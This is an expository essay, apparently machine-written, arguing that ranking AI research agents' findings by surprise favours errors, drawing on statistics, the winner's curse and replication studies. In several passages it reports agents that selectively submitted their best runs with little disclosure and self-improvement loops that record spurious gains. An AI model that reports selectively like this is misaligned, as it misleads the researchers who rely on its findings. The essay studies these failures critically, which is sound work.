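# Why rewarding surprising findings from AI research assistants selects for errors

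## What does it mean to select AI research findings for surprise?

Research agents are AI systems that propose hypotheses, run analyses or experiments and report the results with little human help. They produce more findings than anyone can read, so a person or a program has to choose which few get attention. One common criterion is surprise, meaning how far a finding departs from what an informed observer expected.

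Suppose a hospital gives a research agent records of 20,000 patients' diets, sleep, prescriptions and blood tests. Overnight, the agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, such as whether bad sleepers catch more colds or whether a common painkiller affects cholesterol. A researcher then sorts the results by how striking they are and reads the top ten. This scale is realistic. AutoDiscovery, a tool from the research institute Ai2, tests up to 500 hypotheses in a run, and its users generated more than 46,000 in under four months, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026).

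Selecting findings for surprise raises the share of false ones among those selected, because a mistake is one of the most common reasons a result looks surprising. The error rate among the selected findings can be very different from the agent's overall error rate. If an agent gets 20 of its 1,000 results wrong, its overall error rate is 2%. But if six of those 20 are among the ten most surprising results, a researcher who keeps only those ten has an error rate of 60%. An agent that made ten times as many mistakes might do less harm if most of them were unsurprising, such as real effects it missed and reported as null results, because they would rank too low for anyone to look at them.

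Selection can exaggerate results even when nobody fabricates anything. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the choice in passing or not at all. Once Epoch AI removed the selection that went beyond the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained.

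### Three meanings of "surprising", and novelty

A claim can be surprising because it had a low prior probability, which is the probability that a hypothesis is true, judged before the new evidence. For example, if the agent reports that patients born in March have stronger bones, a doctor might have given that idea a one in 200 chance of being true before seeing the report. This kind of surprise depends only on the claim, so one could rank all 1,000 hypotheses by it before running any tests.

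A result can also be surprising because it changes someone's beliefs a lot. A pharmacist might put the chance that two drugs interact at 1 in 2 before seeing the records and 19 in 20 afterwards, which is a large change even though the interaction was never improbable. Belief can also fall sharply, as when a doctor who felt nearly certain that a standard pill helps sees no benefit in 5,000 patients. Researchers call the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after the evidence Bayesian surprise. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) credits the measure to Itti and Baldi, who counted one "wow" when the probability of a single hypothesis doubles. A strange claim may change beliefs only a little. The doctor who gave the March birthdays 1 chance in 200 might raise that to 1 in 50 after a weak test in their favour and still not believe it.

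A finding can also be surprising because the estimate is unusually large, even if everyone expected the effect. For example, everyone may expect a diet to lower blood pressure by about three points, and the agent reports 15. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a record of some 5,000 test runs of small AI coding agents, contains a real case. Three modified agents came out ahead in their first comparisons. On new tasks, two of them showed no gain (−0.35 and −0.39 points), and the third gained 4.10 points but failed the test across different code repositories. With 96 runs per version, a first comparison of this kind could not rank the versions, and its leader was "ahead by selection".

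Neuroscientists distinguish even more kinds of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions. In its opening example, a person looks out of the window at a snow-covered street after a forecast of sunshine. They may be surprised because the prediction failed, or because the forecaster now deserves less trust. The outsized estimate is surprising in the first sense, as a failed prediction, while Bayesian surprise measures the change in trust.

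Novelty is how far a finding or idea differs from earlier work, and a finding can have either novelty or surprise without the other, in every one of these senses of surprise. Barto and colleagues explain that detecting novelty takes a search of memory, whereas detecting surprise takes an expectation to compare with what happened. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of how people explore a chain of choices, makes the same distinction by measuring novelty as how rarely a person has met a situation, whatever the person expected. The claim that birth dates shape character has a very low prior probability but is not novel, because astrologers have made it for centuries. A tenth trial of an old drug can overturn what doctors believed about it. An estimate can look outsized only if there are earlier estimates to compare it with. Conversely, the first count of beetles on an unvisited island is entirely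 novel but may surprise nobody.

The difference between surprise and novelty matters in practice because novelty is one of the things developers usually train AI systems to aim for when generating research ideas (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026, *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*). The argument about errors depends on surprise, so it applies to novelty only to the extent that untried ideas are also improbable.

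### Where selection acts

Selection is any step that keeps some findings and drops others, and the agent itself often makes the first selection when it chooses which analysis to report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 statistical models to a dataset, ten in each of ten rounds, and then pick one as its final report. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Analysts' limited time used to keep such searches short. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) warns that agents have removed this limit in tests that compare versions of a product, and that each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false result.

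A search program may then choose which lead to pursue. When a pattern in breast-cancer mutations moved AutoDiscovery's estimate of a hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.82, the program flagged it and went on to related hypotheses. Errors at this step spread because later experiments start from them. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) rescored the logs of eight runs in which AI agents tried to speed up language-model training. Of the results that the agents read as improvements, only 16% beat the best so far, but later experiments built on 91%.

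People choose which findings to read, pursue or publish. 苏 (2026), in *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, describes an economic policy researcher who looked through nearly all of the 200-odd AI-written papers that a University of Zurich team had released and thought very few of the topics were worth pursuing.

Training works more slowly, but its effects last longer because it changes what the system will propose next time. Kale and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, to favour research ideas with a high predicted citation count. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that if a novelty reward measures only how unexpected the wording is, a model can raise its score by writing incoherent text.

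Of these examples, only AutoDiscovery selects for surprise by design. Miao and colleagues' agents favoured results that fitted a belief the researchers had assigned to them, and Kale and colleagues rewarded expected citations. But selection for surprise can enter at any of these steps, and the number of results being selected from multiplies across them. If an agent reports the most striking of 100 analyses for each of 1,000 hypotheses, and a researcher reads the top ten reports, those ten were selected from 100,000 analyses. The researcher may have no way of knowing this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working research systems and found that only 38% released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

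### The basic statistics, in whole numbers

If you toss a fair coin ten times, you will get nine or more heads about once in 100 attempts. Before looking at data, statisticians set a significance threshold, most often 1 in 20. A result is then significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than one time in 20. Nine heads meets that threshold, but eight narrowly misses it because chance produces eight or more about once in 18 attempts.

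If you toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each, about 11 of them will show nine or more heads. A researcher who looks only at the ten most striking coins will probably see ten that seem rigged, even though all of them are fair. Each is a false positive, a reported effect that does not exist. Researchers can deliberately create the same situation for AI analysts. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), they removed the treatment's effect from every experiment before an AI analyst searched the data, so any significant result had to be a false positive.

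Real datasets mix true hypotheses with false ones. If 100 of the agent's 1,000 hypotheses in the hospital example are true, a hypothesis drawn at random has a prior probability of 1 in 10. Of the 900 false hypotheses, one in 20 will pass the threshold by chance, which makes 45 false positives. How many of the 100 true ones the agent finds depends on power, the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. If power is 80%, the agent finds 80 of them.

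So it reports 125 findings, and 45 of them are false. That is more than one in three, although the threshold was 1 in 20. People often confuse the two figures. The threshold limits how many false hypotheses slip through; the fraction of reported findings that are false, or false share, depends on prior probability and power as well. (Bayes' theorem gives the general formula.)

High statistical power requires a lot of data. AI coding agents score differently from run to run on the same task, and in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) the scores varied so much that detecting the gain from a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each model. Telling the agents apart on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Someone who stops at five runs still gets the usual number of false positives but finds far fewer true effects. In the hospital example, if power fell from 80% to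 20%, the agent would report 20 true findings and the same 45 false ones.

Replication means testing the same claim again on new data. Suppose all 125 original findings go through a second test with the same threshold and the same 80% power. Of the 80 true findings, 64 pass again and 16 are lost. Of the 45 false ones, about two pass by chance. The list now has 66 findings, about two of them false. The statistician Ronald Fisher insisted in 1935 that no single experiment, however significant, could establish a natural phenomenon, and *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) applies this point to research agents.

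New data are essential for checking a finding. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey and let them vary the analysis within defensible limits. They asked one agent for evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and it found a link that chance alone would match about six times in 10,000. They asked the other for evidence of no link, and its estimate was close to zero. Rerunning either analysis on the same survey would give the same answer, but data from a new group of people could contradict it.

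## Why is a surprising finding more likely to be wrong?

The hospital example gave every hypothesis the same prior probability, 1 in 10. Real hypotheses are not equally plausible, so suppose instead that the agent's 1,000 hypotheses come from two groups. Doctors would expect 500 of them to hold about half the time, and half of those are true. The other 500 would surprise a doctor, and only 1 in 20 of them is true. The agent tests all 1,000 in the same way, with a threshold of 1 in 20 and a power of 80%. On average it gets these results:

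| Hypotheses | True | False | True ones found | False positives | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 expected (prior 0.5) | 250 | 250 | 200 | 12.5 | 6% |
| 500 surprising (prior 0.05) | 25 | 475 | 20 | 23.75 | 54% |
| All 1,000 | 275 | 725 | 220 | 36.25 | 14% |

A researcher who reports every significant result is wrong in 14% of those reports, but one who runs the same tests on the same data and reports only the surprising results is wrong in 54%. The surprising hypotheses produce about twice as many false positives as the expected ones, but only 20 true findings compared with 200. The error rate is higher mainly because so few of the surprising hypotheses are true.

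### The false-share formula

The general formula uses π for the prior probability and α for the significance threshold:

false share = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π]

The numerator is the probability that a hypothesis is false and passes anyway, and the denominator is the probability that it passes at all. For the surprising hypotheses, this gives 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.04), or 54%.

This is Bayes' theorem applied to significance tests. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) uses it to argue that false findings outnumber true ones in many fields. One of its examples is a search through 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. If the study has a 60% chance of detecting each real association, a variant that just passes the 1 in 20 significance threshold has only about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being a real association.

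The formula is easier to use with odds. Pauker (2005) pointed out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that the odds that a hypothesis is true after a positive study are the odds beforehand multiplied by power/α. Here that multiplier is 0.8/0.05, or 16. An expected hypothesis starts at 1 to 1 and ends at 16 to 1. A surprising one starts at 1 to 19 and ends at 16 to 19, slightly worse than even.

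Stronger evidence can make up for the low prior. The surprising hypothesis has prior odds 19 times lower than the expected one, so it needs evidence 19 times as strong to become equally likely. A significance threshold of 1 in 380 would provide that if power stayed at 80%, which takes roughly twice as much data. The false share among the surprising findings would then be 6%, the same as among the expected ones. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that replication works too. A second test on new patients multiplies the odds by 16 again, and the false share among surprising findings that pass both tests is 7%.

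The strength of evidence depends mostly on how rarely a false claim would produce it. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) illustrates this with programs that use recordings of brain activity to reconstruct what a person saw. Suppose a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, because the image generator makes everything look realistic. A realistic picture multiplies the odds that the reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06. A better test is whether the picture can be used to pick out the true image from 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass this test 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, passing multiplies the odds by 90.

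Repeated attempts weaken evidence, as with the 1,000 fair coins. If a false claim has a 1 in 50 chance of looking convincing in any one analysis, it will more likely than not look convincing at least once in about 35 independent analyses. Ioannidis worked out the same effect for research teams. Suppose ten agents test each surprising hypothesis on separate data, and a researcher counts it as a finding if any of them gets a significant result. A false hypothesis then has a 40% chance of being counted as a finding, and the share of findings that are false rises from 54% to 88%.

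### How low are real priors, and how strong is real evidence?

A prior of 1 in 20 is plausible. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues had researchers bet on whether 44 published psychology results would replicate, then used the market prices to estimate the prior probability of each hypothesis. The priors ranged from 0.7% to 66%, with a median of 8.8%. After the first positive result, the median rose to 56%. Dreber and colleagues suggest that the priors may be low because leading journals favour surprising findings. But their calculation assumes that each study's reported significance level is accurate. If some of the original analysts had searched for a significant result, the evidence was weaker than it looked, and the real priors must have been higher to produce the same prices.

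Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed with Ioannidis that false claims are more common than many people think, but argued that his conclusion is partly circular because his model lets no study provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the equations work with any threshold, however strict, and that bias limits credibility even when chance errors become very rare.

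Bias makes surprising findings even less reliable. Ioannidis defined bias as the fraction of analyses that should have found nothing but end up as findings because of how someone designed, analysed or reported the study. If that fraction is 10% in the 1,000-hypothesis example, the false share rises from 6% to 15% among expected findings and from 54% to 77% among surprising ones. Even with unlimited data, and so perfect power and no chance errors, 10% bias would leave a false share of 9% among expected findings and 66% among surprising ones. A bug in an agent's code that creates an effect in one analysis out of ten would have the same result, however many patients the study included.

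### Why the highest estimate overstates the truth

Most questions are about the size of an effect, though so far we have treated every hypothesis as either true or false. Few diets, for example, have exactly zero effect on blood pressure. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* adapts Ioannidis's model to effects that vary continuously. Only a model of this kind can represent an unusually large estimate.

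Suppose the true values of many candidates follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent's estimate x of each candidate adds independent, normally distributed noise with variance s². The estimates then have variance 1 + s², and the truth contributes only 1 of that. On average, the same fraction of any particular estimate is real:

expected truth given x = x / (1 + s²)

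If the noise is as large as the real variation (s = 1), an estimate of 4 has an expected true value of 2. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls a noisy estimate towards its group's average. If that average is not zero, the correction applies to the estimate's distance from it. *SAGE* (2026), a method in which an AI agent searches for better prompts, multiplies that distance by τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ² is the variance of the true values.

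Suppose the agent claims that a diet lowers blood pressure by 15 points. Diets of this kind lower it by 3 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 2 points, and the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of 4. The multiplier for the estimate's distance from the average is 4/(4 + 16), or one fifth. The estimate is 12 points above the average, so the best guess is 3 + 12/5, or 5.4 points. The diet probably works better than most of its kind, but by much less than the agent claims.

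The winner's curse is the tendency of the highest of many noisy estimates to overstate the truth. The name comes from auctions. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the one that most overestimates the oil is likely to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of such cases. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

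An agent that picks the candidate with the highest estimate also tends to overestimate that candidate's value. With s = 1, the highest of 10 estimates averages 2.2, but that candidate's true value averages only 1.1, so the estimate is about 1.1 too high. The highest of 1,000 estimates averages 4.6, and the true value averages 2.3, so the estimate is about 2.3 too high. If every estimate is equally noisy, a wider search finds a better candidate on average but overstates its value by more.

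How much better depends on the noise. For the best of 1,000 candidates:

| Standard deviation of noise (s) | Highest estimate | Its true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The noisiest search produces the most impressive headline and the least valuable winner.

### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in 2006 that the problem, which they called the optimizer's curse, affects anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value, even without an auction or rivals. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

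*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that does not assume normal distributions. The option you chose has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, or you would not have chosen it, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore overstates its value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does, and the best option's overstatement averages zero.

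The average disappointment grows with the number of options. With three equally good options, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54. It is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports a simulation error that had made this reduction look larger than it is. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22.

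People who use models to choose policies often overlook this. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over the past decade. All but two relied on a model's own predictions to estimate how much the chosen policy would gain. Bastani and colleagues proved that these estimated gains can be large and spurious even when the usual justifications for the method hold.

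*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures the curse directly in AI systems that try to improve themselves. In the experiments, small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on another 600 questions that the loop never used to choose between versions. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when it chose on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it chose on 256. With 16 questions, the best version's real lead over the average of its round was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the model and task.

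The winner's curse gets worse when most candidates are harmful. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the new versions in Hu and Tang's runs were real improvements. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by one point, and the test's noise has a standard deviation of one point. The loop will accept the change only when noise raises the measured score by more than one point. In those cases, noise adds about 1.5 points on average, so the change looks like a gain of about half a point. If every candidate were like this, accuracy could fall steadily while the log recorded only improvements.

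### Unequal noise

When every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage changes the estimates but not their order, so the highest is still the best bet. In research, the noise is usually unequal, and shrinkage can then change the order too. In the hospital records, one hypothesis may concern 8,000 patients with high blood pressure and another 500 with a rare blood disorder. With one sixteenth as many patients, the second estimate is about four times as noisy.

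Suppose 1,000 candidates have true values that follow the same bell curve as before. Half have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and half have noise with a standard deviation of 2. The highest raw estimate is about 6.8 and almost always comes from the noisier half. Its expected true value is only about 1.4.

Shrinking each estimate according to its own noise before ranking leaves the precise estimates with four fifths of their value and the noisy ones with one fifth. The winner then almost always comes from the precise half, and its expected true value is about 2.7, nearly double that of the winner under the earlier ranking of the same data.

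If the agent had tested only the 500 precise candidates, the one with the highest raw estimate would also have had an expected true value of about 2.7. Adding the 500 noisy candidates lowers that to 1.4. A wider search can therefore lead to a worse pick when the extra candidates are noisier than the rest. A researcher who sorts an agent's results by effect size may mostly be sorting them by how few patients each one involves.

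Unequal bias causes a similar problem. *Decision System Engineering* notes that when bidders have different biases, the winner tends to be one with a large bias. Likewise, if some of an agent's methods systematically exaggerate, their results will fill the top of the list, and more data will not correct the exaggeration.

### Errors with heavy tails

If all estimates have the same normally distributed noise, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value. This can fail when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Research has many possible sources of such errors. An agent might confuse grams with milligrams, treat the missing-data code 9999 as a blood test result, or match patients to the wrong records.

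For example, suppose true values are normal with variance 1, as before, but the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The expected true value is about 0.7 for an estimate of 3, about 0.2 for an estimate of 10, and only about 0.1 for an estimate of 20. Beyond a certain point, the expected true value falls as the estimate grows, because a huge error becomes a more likely explanation than a huge effect.

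Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about training AI systems on faulty rewards. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose you keep only candidates that score above some bar, and the errors in the scores are independent of the true values. If the errors are heavy-tailed and extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, raising the bar eventually makes the candidates you keep no better than average. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, raising the bar makes the candidates you keep better without limit.

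In the second case, it matters that the noise is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre candidates, with true values between −1 and 1, have noisy scores, and everyone else's score is exact. The noise is normally distributed, so its tails are light, and it averages zero for every candidate. Even so, a high enough score almost certainly belongs to a mediocre candidate with a large positive error. Selection will not reliably find a candidate with a true value above 1, however high the threshold.

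Selection can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising a measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed a strong case in which the largest errors tend to affect the least valuable candidates. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected candidates falls towards the lowest possible value. They also showed that when true value and error are both normally distributed and true value varies more, the average true value of the selected candidates keeps rising even if true value and error are correlated.

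So the practical question is which kind of errors research agents make. Kwa and colleagues looked at two reward models, programs that score an AI's answers during training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Language models' numerical estimates look much worse. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 openly available models on 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. The median error was a factor of about 70, and the worst answer was off by 142 orders of magnitude. These were fairly small models answering without data, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a leading agent makes a huge mistake. But even a few huge errors among 1,000 analyses could fill much of the top ten.

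### Errors that every run shares

Running the analysis many times and averaging the answers can reduce noise. If the errors are independent, averaging 30 runs divides the variance of the noise by 30. In the example with s = 1, this would raise the expected true value of the best of 1,000 candidates from 2.3 to 3.2.

Averaging several runs reduces only the part of the error that differs between them. If a model uses the same wrong conversion factor or misreads a column heading the same way in every run, the average contains the full mistake. The variance of the averaged error is the shared variance plus the unshared variance divided by the number of runs, so it cannot fall below the shared variance.

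In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, shared error typically made up about 91% of the error variance. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by only 1.7% in the median case, while averaging 30 independent answers that were right on average would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Statistically, 30 answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones. After three rounds of debate, the answers within each team differed 93% less, but the shared error was almost unchanged.

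In the example with s = 1, suppose the runs share 90% of the error variance. Averaging 30 runs then raises the expected true value of the best of 1,000 candidates only from 2.29 to 2.35. The runs also agree closely, so someone who judges the noise by how much they differ will wrongly conclude that there is almost none and will hardly shrink the estimate.

Smith and Winkler pointed out that when the same error affects all the options, it raises or lowers their estimates together, and choosing the highest leads to less disappointment. For example, an agent that overstates every diet's effect by two points will still rank the diets correctly. Errors do harm when they repeat in every run on one hypothesis but differ between hypotheses, because the ranking can then favour the hypotheses with the largest errors.

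Using several different models helps somewhat. Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated that 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. But different models often make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5% of the time. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

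The same problem limits how well a second model can check the first. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims as true or false. In the worst case they report, 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. They also give a formula for how often two checkers will accept the same false claim, based on each checker's error rate and the correlation between their errors.

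That formula applies to the 500 surprising hypotheses. Suppose two checks each pass 5% of false claims and 80% of true ones. If their errors are independent, a false claim passes both once in 400 times, and 7% of the claims that pass both are false, as in the replication example. If their errors on false claims instead have a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models' answers, a false claim passes both about once in 70 times, and 30% of the claims that pass both are false.

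### When the argument fails

The link between surprise and error weakens as measurement becomes more precise. If the noise in the example had a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 would have a true value of about 3.2, and its measured value would be only about 0.03 too high. Almost all the candidates near the top of the list would belong there. Precision here means a small total error, including error from bias and bugs, so thirty runs that agree with each other are not enough to establish it.

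The argument also fails if the ranking already uses accurate priors. If the agent shrinks each estimate by the right amount for its noise and its group, then ranks candidates by expected true value, the value it reports for the winner is correct on average, however many candidates it tried. Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy, but Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the priors. Sometimes the data can help. Hu and Tang estimated the right amount of shrinkage from their loops' own scores. With 16 questions, this brought the winners' average measured lead to within 0.6 points of the real one, compared with an error of 5 points without shrinkage.

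Experts can also set their priors too low, so a field where they are badly mistaken in this way is a good place to look for surprising findings. If doctors give each hypothesis in a group a 1 in 20 chance of being true but 3 in 10 are true, 13% of the statistically significant findings are false, rather than the 54% implied by the doctors' prior.

Finally, a surprising finding is no more likely to be wrong than any other if every finding has to pass a check that no error can pass. If an agent claims to have found the factors of a 300-digit number, anyone can check by multiplying them. No answer that passes is wrong, however improbable success seemed. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend checks that come close to this, which they call oracles: independent tests that a fake cannot easily pass. Such a check covers only the claim it tests. Proof-checking software can confirm that a theorem follows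 from its formal definitions, but someone still has to check that those definitions match the announced claim.

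## What do replication studies of human research show?

Since about 2011, researchers have repeated published studies in large batches to see whether the findings hold on new data. Most of this work concerns published findings in general, and the evidence on surprising findings in particular is more limited and weaker.

### The SCORE replications

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) is a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) reports the programme's replication results. The researchers randomly drew papers published from 2009 to 2018 in leading journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, and selected claims that had been reported as positive results. Research teams then tested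 274 of these claims, from 164 papers, either by running the study again or by using an existing dataset that the original authors had not used. Reviewers checked each replication plan before the work began.

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55%) had a significant result in the original direction when replicated, about 9% had one in the opposite direction, and 36% showed no effect. If each paper counts once, the 55% figure becomes 49%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 means one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, and 0.10 means about 1%.

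These rates depend on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 29% to 75%. The sample was also not fully random, because teams took on studies they had the resources to repeat. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that people must agree on a target before they can call such a rate low. Tyner and colleagues accept that the best rate is unknown, since risky research will produce many false leads.

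The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as those originally reported, but less power to detect smaller ones. If the true correlation is only 0.10, a replication with 545 participants, the median in SCORE, detects it about 65% of the time. About a third of replications of a real effect that size would fail, so a failed replication is weaker evidence against an effect than the 99.6% figure suggests.

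### How much of the fall is regression to the mean?

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. It is what the winner's curse looks like when someone measures again. Because SCORE chose only positive results, some fall was certain. To see how much, suppose the true correlation is 0.10 in every study and journals publish only significant results. The average published correlation then depends on the size of the studies:

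| Participants | Chance of a significant result | Average published correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 14% | 0.27 |
| 206 | 30% | 0.18 |
| 545 | 65% | 0.12 |

The median original study in SCORE had a sample of 206. At that size, selection for significance inflates a true effect of 0.10 to a published 0.18, a little over half of the way to 0.25. If the studies each had 80 people, selection would produce the entire fall from 0.25 to 0.10, even with no false hypotheses or bad practice.

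SCORE's choice of positive results added little to this, because authors and journals had already done most of the selecting. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues collected every result behind the claims, and 90% were significant.

Real studies vary in size and in true effect, so estimating how many should replicate requires a model of both. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) simulates replications with samples large enough to detect the published effect 92% of the time if the published estimate is accurate. For a project in experimental economics, the simulated replication rate was 60% and the real one 61%. For psychology, the simulated rate was 54% and the real one 36%, so inflated estimates explained about two thirds of the shortfall from 92%. The model in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) matches the results in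 economics, psychology and social science, assuming only that many true effects are small and that the original studies were too weak to measure them.

Selection for significance explains only part of the replication failures in an analysis that includes SCORE data. In the blog post *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack pooled 134 significant results from SCORE with 88 from an earlier psychology project. He used a method called z-curve, which estimates the studies' average power from the spread of their significant test statistics, correcting for selection. If regression to the mean caused by this selection were the only problem, 68% of exact replications with the original sample sizes should have succeeded. About 42% of the actual replications did. Selection therefore accounts for about 32 points of the 58-point drop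 from 100%, and probably fewer, because many replications had larger samples than the originals and should have done better than 68%.

Regression to the mean therefore explains between half and all of the fall, and the SCORE data suggest it is closer to half. Changes in the world explain some of the rest. One study looked at plumbers whose names began with A or a number, which put them first in the phone book. A 2020 replication could not find the effect because customers had moved to Google. Schimmack examined 36 results with very strong original evidence. Of the 24 whose replications closely matched the original study, 21 held up, compared with six of the other 12.

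Flexible analysis probably explains some of it too. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data of each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original estimate, and 24% led the analyst to report no effect or no clear answer. When results vary this much with the choice of analysis, an author could easily pick a flattering one, even without meaning to.

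A failed replication does not mean the original claim was a false positive. Schimmack estimates that at most 6% of the original significant results were false positives, or 26% at the pessimistic end of the range. This limit assumes that a false hypothesis reaches significance only one time in 20, which is too low if analysts tried several analyses. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* gives bleaker estimates for findings that only just reached significance. Of these, 20% in economics, 30% in psychology and 77% in social science had less than a 5% chance of replicating. If Schimmack's estimate is closer to the truth, selection in these fields mostly exaggerated real effects and only occasionally promoted nonexistent ones.

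### Do surprising findings replicate less often?

The best direct evidence is a single correlation from *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). For that paper, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Of the 97 with positive original results, 35 (36%) replicated. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately estimated, about 89 would have replicated.

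The project also had ratings of how surprising each original result was. The rank correlation between surprise and successful replication was −0.244. If replication falls steadily as surprise rises, this means about 46% of the less surprising half replicated, compared with about 26% of the more surprising half. With only 97 studies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.42 to −0.05, so the gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 35 percentage points.

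The figure deserves even less trust because it is one of 65 correlations in the same table, from an analysis that the Open Science Collaboration described as exploratory. About three in 65 would pass a threshold of 1 in 20 by chance. In its favour, the correlation has the same sign on all five measures of replication, though it is weaker on three. But the measures overlap heavily, so they are far from five separate confirmations.

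The correlation is also not adjusted for other differences between the studies. In social psychology, 25% of the findings replicated, compared with 50% in cognitive psychology. If the social psychology findings were also more surprising, surprising findings would replicate less often overall even if surprise made no difference within either field.

The gap in psychology between the replication rates of expected and surprising findings is smaller than the simple theory might suggest. In the example with 500 expected and 500 surprising hypotheses, replications with 92% power would succeed for about 87% of the expected findings and 43% of the surprising ones. That gap of 43 points is about twice the one in psychology. But the example assumes two sharply different groups and perfect knowledge of which findings belong to each, whereas real ratings of surprise are rough and most psychology findings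 fall somewhere in the middle.

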